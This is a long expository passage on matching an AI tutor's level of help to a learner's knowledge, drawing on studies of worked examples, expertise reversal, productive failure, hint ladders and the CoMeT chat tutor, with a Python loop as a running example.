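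Newer work relies more on that kind of test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, multiple-choice questions about the user after real conversations. The questions covered 13 traits, including education and how sophisticated the user's reasoning seemed. They then compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers, trained so that a copy of the model that had never seen the conversation would give the same answers when it received them. Editing the numbers changed Llama's answer about the user 78% of the time, against 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time.

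Holmov and colleagues measured what a model's internal state implies about the user, whether or not it is true. Their measure gives education two values, school and university, so it would not separate the engineer from a learner at university. Averaged over conversations, all three models leaned, with low confidence, towards the same default user, a European man on a middle income. A user who reveals little may get a reply shaped partly by that default.

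Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of the user's expertise inside two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They recorded each model's internal state on sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and on sentences written as if by an expert, then subtracted the novice average from the expert average. Adding this difference to the model's state while it answered work questions made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences or less familiar words, and subtracting it made them easier. The model's state also shifted in the expert direction when users gave an occupation relevant to their question. So a model's internal estimate of expertise can affect how it explains things, even when the question is the same.

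Personal details unrelated to skill could also change the estimate. Fuentes and Mueller report no significant differences by gender or race when results are averaged over 20 occupations, but they found some within particular occupations. These differences mostly didn't affect how hard the answers were to read, though stating a high or low income did change the answers. Stating a relevant occupation narrowed the gaps in two of the models but often widened them in the third. The experiment used explicit statements such as "I'm a woman", which may not represent ordinary chats. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, probes trained on stated cues scored 0.98 or more out of 1 on similar sentences, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

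Larger models show related behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to describe the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models in words. The descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation gave enough evidence to infer them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Arabic, and the descriptions indicated that the model had wrongly identified the user as a non-native speaker from slight cues. The researchers traced the problem to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, so the mistake may not be typical. The descriptions can also contain invented details. Still, a message like "my loop print 9 number" could trigger the same kind of mistake.

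A chatbot can get information about a user from outside the conversation. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model a logged-in user's email address and can store facts about the user in memory files. They gave models the identities of different people and found small changes in behaviour. For instance, Claude rated its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower on average for well-known AI researchers than for ordinary people. The study was about recognising names, so it doesn't show how a model treats a weak user. But the models mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning in under 1% of the main trials, so reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what it has assumed about someone.

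### Which evidence to use first

The best evidence is the user's own work on the task. If the Python snippet with the loop also has a stray `<-`, R's assignment symbol, the user probably knows R and is new to Python. A tidy program with one wrong number suggests the user is missing a fact, while mistakes in every line suggest the user needs more than one fact. A colleague or another AI may have written the code, though, and the assistant can learn more from what the user changes next.

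What users do also provides much more evidence than what they say. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Copa, a classroom assistant built on GPT-5 that helped 33 pairs of high-school students program physics simulations. Over three sessions, each pair produced about 213 logged actions and only 7 exchanges with Copa. Copa estimated progress from both the state of the students' programs and what they said, and kept the two separate because students can get a program working without being able to explain it. The study did not compare Copa with a version that lacked these estimates, so it cannot show that they improved learning.

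If the user's work doesn't show whether they have a skill, the assistant can ask. Copa did this when students wanted a direct solution or showed a misconception, and it asked less often as their programs improved. The most useful questions are hard to answer correctly by luck. With the parameters above, a right answer raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.66 because one in five people without the skill would guess correctly. If only one in twenty would guess what `range(2, 5)` produces, a right answer to that question raises the estimate to 0.89. Asking "do you understand `range`?" is easier on the user but less informative, since people often misjudge what they know. "Have you used Python before?" is a reasonable compromise for someone who plainly wants the line fixed and would resent a quiz. A stored memory that the user works in R gives similar information, but it may be out of date.

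Writing style should come after both, if the assistant uses it at all. It can mislead even as a measure of language ability. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict learners' language level from their essays, and found that the probes did not generalize to other collections of essays. Grammar is even weaker evidence of programming skill.

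Age, gender, income and nationality are worse still, and an assistant gains little by using them. At most they would change the starting estimate, which evidence from the task soon outweighs. Suppose an assistant started one group of users at 0.40 and another at 0.20. After two right answers, a user's estimate would be 0.95 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. But until then, everyone in the second group would have received more help, or simpler help, than their own work called for, because of who they were.

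## Choosing how much help to start with

Once the assistant has a rough idea of what the user wants and whether they know how `range` counts, it has to choose a first reply. For someone who only wants the task finished, more help is usually better, and it may matter most to those who know least. *Not All Scaffolds Are Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people debugged programs, most of them with recordings of where an expert looked in the code. Programming expertise went with much better results among those who worked without help (a correlation of 0.58), but made no clear difference among those who had it. The experiment measured only how well people debugged with the help available, not what they could do afterwards.

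For someone who wants to learn, the choice is harder, and researchers disagree about it. Some would show a beginner how to solve a problem before asking them to solve one. Others would let the beginner try and fail first, then teach them.

### Why beginners need more to go on

The case for showing first is based on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. In the review *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) explains that working memory can hold very little new information, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and organised knowledge stored there takes up little room in working memory when recalled. An experienced programmer therefore sees `for i in range(1, 10):` as one familiar thing. A first-week learner has to keep in mind that `i` changes on each pass, that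 `range` supplies its values, that the range includes the first number but not the last, and that the indented line repeats.

Without stored knowledge to direct them, beginners try one change after another, more or less at random. This search uses up working memory, leaving little for noticing why a change worked. For instance, the learner with the loop might change the 1 to a 0 and get ten numbers. If they were only counting lines, they would think they had fixed the loop, although it now runs from 0 to 9.

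A worked example shows a problem with its full solution, so the student doesn't have to search for one. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies with students from elementary school to college. Worked examples raised mathematics scores by 0.48 SD on average, whether students used them to learn a skill or to practise it. Examples of correct solutions helped more than examples of incorrect ones or a mixture of the two.

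Barbieri and colleagues also found smaller gains in studies that asked students to explain the examples to themselves. Explaining did help in Aleven and Koedinger's geometry experiment, possibly because the tutor checked every explanation. Without such checks, prompts to explain may only add to a beginner's mental load. The studies with and without prompts may also have differed in other ways.

More help need not mean a longer explanation. Asher and colleagues recruited only people who knew little about the subject of their trial. They suggest that such novices may learn as much by comparing their answer with the right one as by reading why it was wrong. They think tutoring may help novices more by breaking up the problem than by explaining mistakes. That would favour giving the first-week learner a smaller loop with its output beside it rather than three paragraphs on how `range` works.

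### How the same help can hold people back

Following guidance also takes working memory. A person who already knows the material still has to read the guidance, match it to what they know and reconcile any differences. This effort is worthwhile for a beginner because it replaces a search that would have taken more effort, but it is wasted for someone who could have managed alone. Kalyuga explains expertise reversal this way. If the engineer received a full lesson on loops, they would have to check each sentence against what they already know from R to find the one fact they are missing.

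The most direct evidence comes from experiments that followed the same trainees as they learned. In one that Kalyuga reviews, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without explanations written into them. At first, those with explanations scored 1.67 SD higher on one test and 1.89 SD higher on another. After intensive training, those without explanations scored 0.44 and 0.88 SD higher. But the early comparison included only 17 people and the later one only 30.

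Help can also lose most of its value without becoming harmful. In another of these experiments, worked examples beat unaided practice by 0.90 SD when trainees first learned to program relay circuits. After training, the advantage had shrunk to 0.23 SD.

The effect also applies to language. Yeung and colleagues, whose experiments Kalyuga describes, gave readers a text with hard words defined either directly above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-graders understood more with the definitions above the words (0.30 SD), while university students understood more with the glossary (0.53 SD). Eighth-graders from remedial English classes also did better with the definitions above the words, but only by 0.13 SD. An assistant that defines "index" or "argument" inside the sentence may therefore help a user with limited English a little and slow down a fluent one.

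Whether guidance helps or gets in the way also depends on how hard the task is for that person. Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as a burner to stand for temperature, to a simulation of how gases behave. When the simulation dealt with two quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it dealt with three, the pictures helped everyone. So an experienced programmer may still want a lot of guidance on a hard enough problem.

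A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gives the best estimate of the effect's overall size. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers, reports that it covered 60 studies with 176 effects and almost 6,000 participants. Compared with low support, high support raised learning by 0.505 SD among students with little prior knowledge and lowered it by 0.428 SD among students with much prior knowledge. With high support, an average student in the first group would move from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and one in the second group would drop to about the 33rd.

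The effect grew with age and was strongest in higher education, though few studies covered primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities. This suggests that a chatbot's level of help matters more when an adult asks about code than when a child asks about a poem.

The averages are harder to apply to one person. Learning and the Brain notes that prior knowledge and support both run along a scale, with no exact line between low and high, so an assistant can't work out from the two figures how much a user must know before an extra explanation starts to hurt. Some users in the middle must do about equally well with either level of support. Most of the studies that Kalyuga reviewed also compared different people at each level of knowledge, and beginners and experts may differ in more than what they know.

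### The case for letting beginners struggle first

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, argue that students should work on a problem before anyone teaches them the concept it needs. They usually fail, and then a teacher explains the concept, starting from what they tried. Kapur and Roll think that students who are taught first often learn a method without seeing why it takes the form it does, while those who have already struggled with the problem know what a solution has to do and where their own ideas fell short.

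Their main example is an experiment Kapur published in 2012, with 133 students aged 14 and 15 in Singapore. Some classes spent 40 minutes trying to invent a way to measure which of three footballers scored most consistently over 20 seasons. Groups came up with six solutions on average, but none found the standard deviation, the usual measure. The teacher then compared their solutions and taught the standard deviation. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the standard deviation with worked examples before students solved the footballer problem.

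On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first calculated standard deviations as well as the others. They did better on questions about why the formula works and on a new kind of problem. Students who had produced more solutions also scored higher, though they may simply have been better at mathematics. Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between the classes may account for part of the result.

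Kapur and Roll say that failure is productive only if students can make progress with what they already know, try several approaches, and judge for themselves how well each one works. Instruction must then follow. *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure* (2019) adds that a problem's difficulty depends on how well it matches the learner's prior knowledge, so a problem that suits one student may be too hard for another. Kapur and Roll recommend using the method for three to five central ideas a semester, not in every lesson.

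Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) and found an average advantage of 0.36 SD for solving problems before instruction. According to Kapur and Roll, the advantage was in understanding and applying ideas to new problems, and it reached 0.58 SD in the studies that followed the method's principles most closely. Both orders worked equally well for learning a procedure. The method also had no advantage among second and fifth graders, according to Tech & Learning's *Study*. Kapur developed the method and co-wrote the meta-analysis, so independent replication would be useful.

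*Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) describes a course that added optional problems before the teaching. Exam results in the next four years were 0.28 to 0.59 SD above those of earlier years. The study had no control group, so other changes between the years could have contributed.

*Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm* (Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara, 2024) reports an experiment similar to the loop example, with beginners learning to use lists in Python. Students in the third week of a course had to write a program that kept the last seven temperatures from a weather station. Half tried this for 30 minutes and then had 15 minutes of teaching on lists, while the other half had the teaching first. Both groups then worked on a similar problem about heart rates, and did so again two weeks later.

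| Students who solved the problem | Weather station | Heart rates, same day | Heart rates, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught first | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Tried first | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The students who tried first failed more at the start and forgot less. But with 16 students, a final gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. One of the three students who failed at the end had also failed every earlier attempt. Suriyaarachchi and colleagues also note that other researchers taught operating systems this way and could not reproduce the advantages found in other subjects.

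Those who favour direct guidance reply that the best order depends on element interactivity, the number of connected pieces a learner must hold in working memory at once. Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction*, suggest that it may explain why the two schools keep getting opposite results. *Beyond Problem-Solving* explains that the number depends on the learner as well as the material, because prior knowledge joins several pieces into one.

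Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, randomly assigned 85 middle-school pupils to explicit teaching followed by an investigation, or to the reverse. Pupils who knew less learned more when the teaching came first, and pupils who knew more did better starting with the investigation. Kalyuga reports a similar pattern among engineering students learning about electrical circuits. The less knowledgeable students did 0.33 SD better when they saw a worked example before each problem rather than after it, while the others did 0.37 SD worse.

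Kapur and Roll argue that productive failure works for all ability groups if the design is good. This is compatible with Zhang and Sweller's result, because a group can be weak in mathematics generally and still know enough to make progress on a particular problem. A beginner who can't make any progress doesn't meet the conditions Kapur and Roll set.

Both schools also eventually teach the concept. They disagree about whether to teach it before or after half an hour of trying, so neither supports an assistant that withholds the answer and never explains it. A teacher can make sure students get the explanation after struggling, but a chatbot can't, because a frustrated user may close the window first.

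The user with the loop has also made an attempt and seen it stop one short, so an explanation now would come after a failure, though a much smaller one than Kapur's students had. They have little left to discover by struggling further, because `range` leaves out its last number by convention, which a learner can see in the output but can't work out from first principles.

### Experiments that varied the level of help

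Borek, McLaren and colleagues (2009), in *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?*, compared three levels of help in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Undergraduates had 40 minutes to mix two solutions whose reaction would heat the mixture to the right temperature for warming food on a camping trip. They had to discover that the rise in temperature is proportional to the concentration of the solutions.

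Students with the least help found out only whether their final answer was right. Those with a middle level of help could ask for hints, each more explicit than the last, and the software interrupted them only if they went far off track. Those with the most help were told what to do before every step, and the software rejected any other step, even one that would have worked.

On a test afterwards, all three groups scored between 60% and 63% on standard exercises. On questions about the underlying ideas, students given the middle level of help scored 62%, those given the most scored 54%, and those given the least scored 47%. One student with the least help wrote, "It makes me feel really stupid", and one with the most help compared the experience to "communist chemistry".

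The middle level reliably helped only students who scored in the upper half on the pretest. Those in the lower half also did best with it, but the difference could be due to chance. Borek and colleagues suggest that stronger students were better at deciding when to ask for a hint, which would fit earlier evidence that some students ask too rarely or too soon. If so, help on request is a poor starting point for a beginner, even when the hints are good.

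The results call for some caution because technical faults removed 63 students from the two groups given more help, leaving 16 with the middle level and 23 with the most, compared with 47 with the least. The researchers also dropped seven students who scored below 25% on the final test, and their level of help may have served these students worst.

Tithi's group at North Carolina State University tested more directly whether people with different knowledge need different help. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (Tithi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports on 155 undergraduates who used a tutor for logical proofs. All solved some proofs alone during training and studied examples in between. One group clicked through finished proofs. Another filled in missing links in guided examples, with a hint for each link. A third had to find and correct planted errors in buggy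 examples, without hints.

The table shows how often students applied the rules of logic correctly on a final test without hints. Tithi and colleagues had split them into halves by pretest score.

| Prior knowledge of logic | Finished proofs | Guided examples | Buggy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 71.8% | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| Upper half | 74.4% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Guided examples helped the students who knew less, but buggy examples did not. The students who knew more did best with buggy examples, but guided examples were less than three points behind. The experiment is therefore better evidence that beginners need guidance than that guidance harms people who know more.

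Beginners got little from the buggy examples, perhaps more because the examples lacked hints than because they contained planted errors. When students made a mistake in a buggy example, their next step was another mistake 51% of the time. In guided examples, which offered hints, students asked for one after 44% of their mistakes. Both new kinds of example also took longer, about 1.1 to 1.2 hours of training compared with 0.8 for the finished proofs, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

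In a follow-up with 113 students, *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) used knowledge tracing to give guided examples to students who were behind earlier classes on the rules they needed, and buggy examples to those who were ahead. Students whose examples were chosen this way averaged 72.3 out of 100 on the final test, in a score that combined accuracy, speed and length of proof. Students who got a random mixture averaged 65.7. Among students who had started in the lower half, the averages were 69.8 and 60.4.

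The results from a third group complicate the case for matching help to knowledge. For these students, the choices came from a program trained on the records of an earlier class to produce high scores quickly. It chose guided examples 60% of the time and buggy ones only 4%, and its students averaged 72.5. Those in the upper half scored 77.9, against 75.3 with knowledge tracing and 71.2 with the random mixture, so knowledgeable students in this tutor evidently did not need the harder format to do well. The software also kept choosing throughout the training, so none of these gains can be attributed to the starting level alone.

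### A starting rule for the loop

For a user who wants to learn, the evidence supports starting with more help the less they know about the task at hand. The help should come with something for them to do, since the guided examples beat finished proofs that students only clicked through. Applied to the loop, the rule might look like this:

| What the user's work suggests | First reply |
|---|---|
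| They don't know what `range` does | Show that `range(1, 6)` gives 1 to 5, say that it stops before its second number, and ask them to change their own line |
| They know loops but expect `range` to include its last number | Tell them that Python leaves it out, and let them fix the line |
| They know the rule and slipped | Point to the 10 |

For a bug this small, the three replies differ by only a sentence or two, and a wrong choice does little harm. The choice matters more for larger tasks. If the task were to read a file of marks and print the averages, a beginner would do better starting from a similar program with a few lines left to complete, while someone who already reads files in Python might need only the name of a function. A user who knows a little could reasonably start with either, and the assistant can change the level once it sees what they do with the first reply. Someone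 who wants only a working loop should get the corrected line, however much they know.

The rule depends on the user's knowledge of the task, not on general ability. Kalyuga defines expertise as the ability to perform a specific kind of task fluently, and notes that even a preschool child can therefore be an expert at folding paper. The chemistry and logic experiments likewise sorted students by a pretest on the topic. So on a loop exercise, a brilliant chemist in the first week of a programming course should start with the worked example, while a student who is failing the course but has written fifty loops should start with a nudge.

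The right starting level can also change from one question to the next. The engineer needs one sentence about `range`, but if they next ask about a part of Python that has no counterpart in R, they are a beginner again and may want a worked example. An assistant that had classified them as an expert after the first question would start with too little help on the second.

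## Raising and reducing help as the user works

An assistant's first reply is partly a guess about how much help the user needs, and what the user does next shows how good the guess was. Suppose the assistant tells the learner with the loop that `range` stops before its second number. If the learner then writes `range(1, 11)`, that was enough help, but if they write `range(1, 9)`, they need more. The rule in contingent help is that the helper gives more help after the learner fails and less after they succeed.

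### The rule from human tutoring

The rule comes from studies of face-to-face teaching. David Wood, a psychologist at the University of Nottingham, watched mothers help small children build a pyramid from 21 blocks. In *The Why?*, a lecture to reading teachers, Wood (2021) sorts a tutor's help into five levels. The last column applies these levels to the loop.

| Level | What the tutor does | For the loop that stops at 9 |
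|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comment in general terms | Say that it isn't quite right yet |
| 2 | Name something specific to do or look for | Suggest checking the last number printed |
| 3 | Also point to the place | Highlight the 10 in the code |
| 4 | Offer a choice | Ask whether 10 or 11 belongs there |
| 5 | Do the step | Write `range(1, 11)` |

A tutor who follows the rule steps in as soon as the learner is in trouble, and raises the help by one level at once if that doesn't work. If the learner succeeds with help at level 3, the tutor tries level 1 or 2 the next time the same difficulty comes up. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, add that after about three cues, each more explicit than the last, the tutor gives the answer or demonstrates the step.

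Wood says few people do this, though it sounds obvious. Tutors often repeat what they have just said and add more detail, which makes it harder to follow. They also find it hard to hold back while someone struggles with something they could do themselves. Wood counts about 20 studies of contingent tutoring and thinks they support it fairly well, though he is judging a theory he helped to develop.

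### Why a low start depends less on the first estimate

Wood treats every tutoring move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs. A small hint is a low-risk test because, if the assistant has overestimated the user, the hint fails and the assistant can give more help in the next reply. If it has underestimated the user and begins with the finished line, it can't take the line back. It also gets no evidence of what the user could have done, because anyone can paste a finished line.

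How much help a user needs to succeed is also more informative than success alone. Wood and Wood tested this with QUADRATIC, a program that taught algebra to 42 pupils aged 14 and 15. Nearly all eventually finished every task, so counting successes did not separate strong pupils from weak ones. But their speed, errors and requests for help together accounted for 63% of the variation in their scores on an earlier algebra test. A system can therefore improve a poor initial estimate of a user's ability by tracking how much help the user needs.

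If an assistant always starts with the least help, beginners may get several useless hints before one they can use. The experiments with worked examples favoured giving beginners more help at the outset. If the user's work shows that they don't know what `range` does, the assistant can start with more help and then adjust it by the same rule.

### Hint ladders and fading in tutoring systems

Tutoring systems apply the rule with a hint ladder, a fixed order of hints, each giving away more than the last. The final one, the bottom-out hint, gives the answer. One such system, QUADRATIC, had five levels, from general feedback to a demonstration of the next step, and kept track of which level the pupil had reached. If a pupil got the next move right after a level 3 hint, the next hint they asked for came from level 2. If they asked for more help instead, they got a level 4 hint.

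Pupils who started with less knowledge of algebra succeeded after a hint about as often as the others (probabilities of 0.62 and 0.60), so the ladder seems to have given both groups hints they could use. But Wood and Wood did not compare the ladder with any other way of giving hints, so the study can't show that it taught more.

Fading applies the same idea to worked examples. For the program that reads a file of marks and prints the averages, the learner might first study a complete version, then one with the last step missing, then one with two steps missing, until they write the whole thing. A fixed schedule removes the same steps at the same time for every learner. In adaptive fading, the system removes a step when its estimate of the learner's skill at that step is high enough, and restores it if the estimate falls.

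Suppose the system stops showing a step once its estimate that the learner knows it passes 0.90. With the knowledge-tracing values used earlier, two correct answers on the step raise the estimate to 0.93, so the system leaves the step blank in the next problem. If the learner then gets it wrong, the estimate drops to 0.68 and the system shows the step again in the following problem.

The evidence that such matching improves learning is mixed. In the logic tutor that Tithi's group built, students did better when knowledge tracing moved them on to harder examples than when they got a random mixture, but students whose software almost never chose the harder kind did just as well. According to *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), van de Pol and colleagues found in a 2015 study of ordinary classrooms that highly contingent support raised achievement only when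 teachers gave help infrequently.

### CoMeT, a ladder for conversation

A tutoring system can usually check whether a step is right, but in a chat, a learner may answer the tutor's question, fix the program without replying, or write about something else. Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a chat tutor beside a sketchpad and a code editor, to apply the contingent rule in this setting.

CoMeT bases its help on the separate decisions within a task, rather than giving or withholding help on the task as a whole. The researchers list in advance the decisions that each program depends on, which they call decision points. For example, one task is to calculate a bus fare that is higher "before 9am", and one decision is whether 9:00 itself counts. CoMeT tracks which decisions are still open separately from how far up the ladder of help it has gone, so that help can fall when the learner is making progress,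 even if they haven't settled the decision yet.

The ladder has three questions and an ending:

- On rung 1, CoMeT names the decision and points to where the answer lies.
- On rung 2, it asks the same question with a hint that narrows the search.
- On rung 3, it works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply it to their own.
- After that it concedes. It makes the decision itself, gives the reason, and goes on with the program on that basis.

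If the learner uses the help, which Hou and colleagues call take-up, CoMeT returns to rung 1. If they don't, it goes up a rung. If they ask something it can simply answer, it answers and stays on the same rung. Learners can't restart the count by switching from asking for help to asking for the code, and CoMeT never asks again about a decision it has conceded. The paper describes three questions before the concession, though some prompts in its appendix have CoMeT concede after two.

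The loop has two decisions, where to start and where to stop, and the user's code already starts correctly at 1. A learner who found the stopping point hard might go through the ladder like this:

| What the learner does | Rung | What CoMeT would do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a fix | 1 | Name the open decision, where the loop should stop, and point to the 10 in the code and the 9 at the end of the output |
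| Repeats that they just want it to work | 2 | Ask whether `range(1, 10)` ever produces 10 |
| Replies that they don't know | 3 | Show that `range(1, 6)` gives 1 to 5 because it leaves out its second number, and ask what that means for a loop that must reach 10 |
| Changes the 10 to 11 | Back to 1 | Treat the decision as settled and move to the next one, if there is one |

If the learner were still stuck after rung 3, CoMeT would explain that it is using 11 because `range` stops before its second number, then write the line. Whether or not they needed that last step, if they later wrote a loop to print the even numbers up to 20 and it stopped at 18, help would begin again at rung 1. The engineer, who wanted the line at once, would have to go through the same questions, so this kind of ladder suits only users who want to learn.

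CoMeT returns to the bottom rung, whereas QUADRATIC came down one level at a time. Wood and Wood thought someone who has just needed a lot of help may need a little help with the next problem too. Hou and colleagues prefer the full return because it gives control back to a learner who has shown they can make the decision. But a weak learner who always needs rung 3 has to go through two failed questions at each new decision. The study didn't compare the two rules, so it doesn't show which is better for such a learner.

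CoMeT's least certain step is judging whether the learner has taken up the help. It first looks for wording or code that the researchers specified in advance for each decision. If that is inconclusive, a language model gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is unclear, a long enough message counts as take-up. A general chatbot would have no such list and would have to work out the decisions from each request.

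### The CoMeT study

Hou and colleagues compared three tutors, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. An unrestricted assistant answered questions and wrote code as soon as the learner asked. A question-only tutor never helped with the content unless the learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. CoMeT's contingent tutor followed the ladder. The analysis included 131 adults, about one in five with no Python experience. Each completed three short Python tasks with a different tutor for each, in an order balanced across participants.

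| Average or share per session | Unrestricted | Question-only | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Messages from the learner | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| How hard the learner had to think (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
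| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Learners said they had to think about as hard with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, and found CoMeT modestly less frustrating. But when they had to name the most frustrating of the three systems, 40 people chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor. CoMeT also took more than three times as many messages as the unrestricted assistant.

Hou and colleagues report that the unrestricted assistant gave away the whole answer in three in five sessions, the question-only tutor in one in six, and CoMeT in one in sixteen. For CoMeT and the question-only tutor, though, they count only sessions in which the tutor gave way because the learner gave up or had been stuck too long. The count leaves out programs that CoMeT wrote after the learner had settled the decisions or after CoMeT had conceded them, and CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat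 about as often as the unrestricted assistant did. CoMeT's lower rate is good evidence that fewer learners reached the point of giving up, but it doesn't show that they wrote more of the code themselves.

The study didn't test learners without help, so it can't show whether anyone learned more. Learners rated their understanding of the finished program slightly higher with CoMeT than with the question-only tutor (3.66 against 3.40 out of 5), but people judge their own learning poorly. The analysis also left out 30 people who didn't finish all three tasks, and some of the weakest learners may have been among them.

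In the logs, learners resolved the difficulty in their next message 37.0% of the time after rung 1 of the ladder, 27.5% after rung 2 and 21.8% after rung 3. If the same difficulty went through all three rungs at those rates, about 36 learners in 100 would still need the concession. For them, the early hints would take time and might teach little, which is a reason to start higher when there is good evidence that someone is a beginner.

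CoMeT reduced its help 551 times, and the researchers examined 515 of these cases. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In many others, the learner had just pasted in a revised plan or program. To judge whether the tutor was right to reduce help, the researchers checked how often it later had to concede a decision that was still open then. This happened for 30.3% of the open decisions after a full explanation, 25.9% after pasted work and 20.4% after a bare claim that all was well. When the learner had written about a different decision, it happened 65.0% of the time, although that figure comes from only 20 decisions.

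Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply addresses the decision in question, and worry less about how much it explains. This check is a sensible way to judge whether a hint reached the learner, but it is a weaker test of understanding. A learner who says "it's fine" and moves on may never ask again, and then nothing prompts CoMeT to concede. A later task done without help would show which learners had understood and which had only stopped asking.

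### What a chatbot does without a ladder

Contingent help has to start at a level that can be both raised and reduced, and an ordinary chatbot may start too high. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* found that nearly every chatbot reply in the student conversations it analysed was an explanation or a full solution, and only 43 (0.3%) were hints. If an assistant starts with an explanation and it fails, the assistant has only the solution left to offer. The chatbot was GPT-4o-mini, used in a university AI course in 2024 and 2025 and instructed only to be a helpful assistant. Newer models, or the same one with teaching instructions, may behave differently.

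After a reply that gave an explanation, students' most common next message was a question about a concept (40.5%), while after a solution it was another request to write something (29.7%). The amount of help added almost nothing to predictions of their exam scores once the researchers had allowed for earlier marks and the kinds of message each student sent. But nearly every reply gave a lot of help, so the amount varied too little to show whether giving less would have mattered.

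In *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) examined which replies in the same conversations came before progress. They used a language model, Gemma 4, to classify whether each student's next message moved the work forward, for example by applying the reply or asking a useful follow-up question. Students moved forward most often after the chatbot checked their work (82.4%) and least often after a direct answer with little explanation (62.7%). The rates after stepwise guidance (78.0%) and hints (76.9%) were close to the highest.

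Overall, the kind of reply explained little of what happened next, but it mattered more when students were struggling. Among students who seemed overloaded while debugging, 15.4% still had the same problem after a direct answer, against 8.3% after other replies. When overloaded students asked for code, their confusion eased after 24.8% of replies with stepwise guidance and 15.6% of replies without it. These results are consistent with adjusting help to the user's state, but students who ask for bare answers may differ from those who ask for a check. The analysis also leaves out students who didn't write again, some of whom may have gotten what they needed.

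The two studies are not independent evidence, because they use the same students and conversations. They also label the replies very differently. Abrar and colleagues found a hint in 74% of the replies to overloaded students, but the other study found almost none. This is probably because the other study gives each reply a single level of help, while Abrar and colleagues also record features that a reply can combine, such as a hint alongside a solution. Their result for hints is therefore weak evidence about replies that offer only a hint.

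### When help never falls, or never rises

Hou and colleagues cite *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of English classes, as evidence that step-by-step AI support makes less proficient learners dependent. The researchers gave 157 eighth-graders at a South Korean middle school a writing assistant for six weeks. At the teacher's request, it guided students through each sentence in steps and didn't give them answers. It chose a type of help for each message, but had no rule for giving less help as a student improved.

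Even the lowest-scoring students wrote well with the tool, and 86.2% of the sentences they built were grammatical. Two or three weeks later, everyone wrote an essay on the same topic without help. The highest-scoring students correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with the tool, while the lowest-scoring students correctly reused 14.0%. In a sample of 15 students, the weakest writers asked the tool to produce all or part of a sentence in nearly a quarter of their messages, while the strongest more often asked for single words or checked their work.

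This is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. The researchers grouped students by their scores on the later essay, so students who remembered fewer sentences were more likely to be in the low group. The study had no class without the tool, so these students might have done just as badly without it. Heavy use of help can be temporary. One of Wood and Wood's pupils asked for help at almost every step, later stopped, and made one of the largest gains in the group.

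Myung and colleagues blame withheld answers and the pressure of a 45-minute lesson. Low-scoring students showed confusion or annoyance about 11 times per writing session, compared with about 4 for high scorers. Most often, they kept replying "I don't know" while the tool continued to guide them. A contingent tutor would have given them the answer by then. So the tool may have failed these students both because its help never rose far enough and because it never fell.

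Tutors that only ask questions have the same fault to a greater degree. In the CoMeT study, learners showed signs of distress in 16.0% of sessions with the question-only tutor, compared with 8.4% with CoMeT and 0.8% with the unrestricted assistant. Programs also failed more often with the question-only tutor than with CoMeT, about 5.4 times a session compared with 4.1. Hou and colleagues cite a classroom study by Westbye and colleagues in which pupils with a question-only assistant went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part. Other learners switch the restrictions off when they can.

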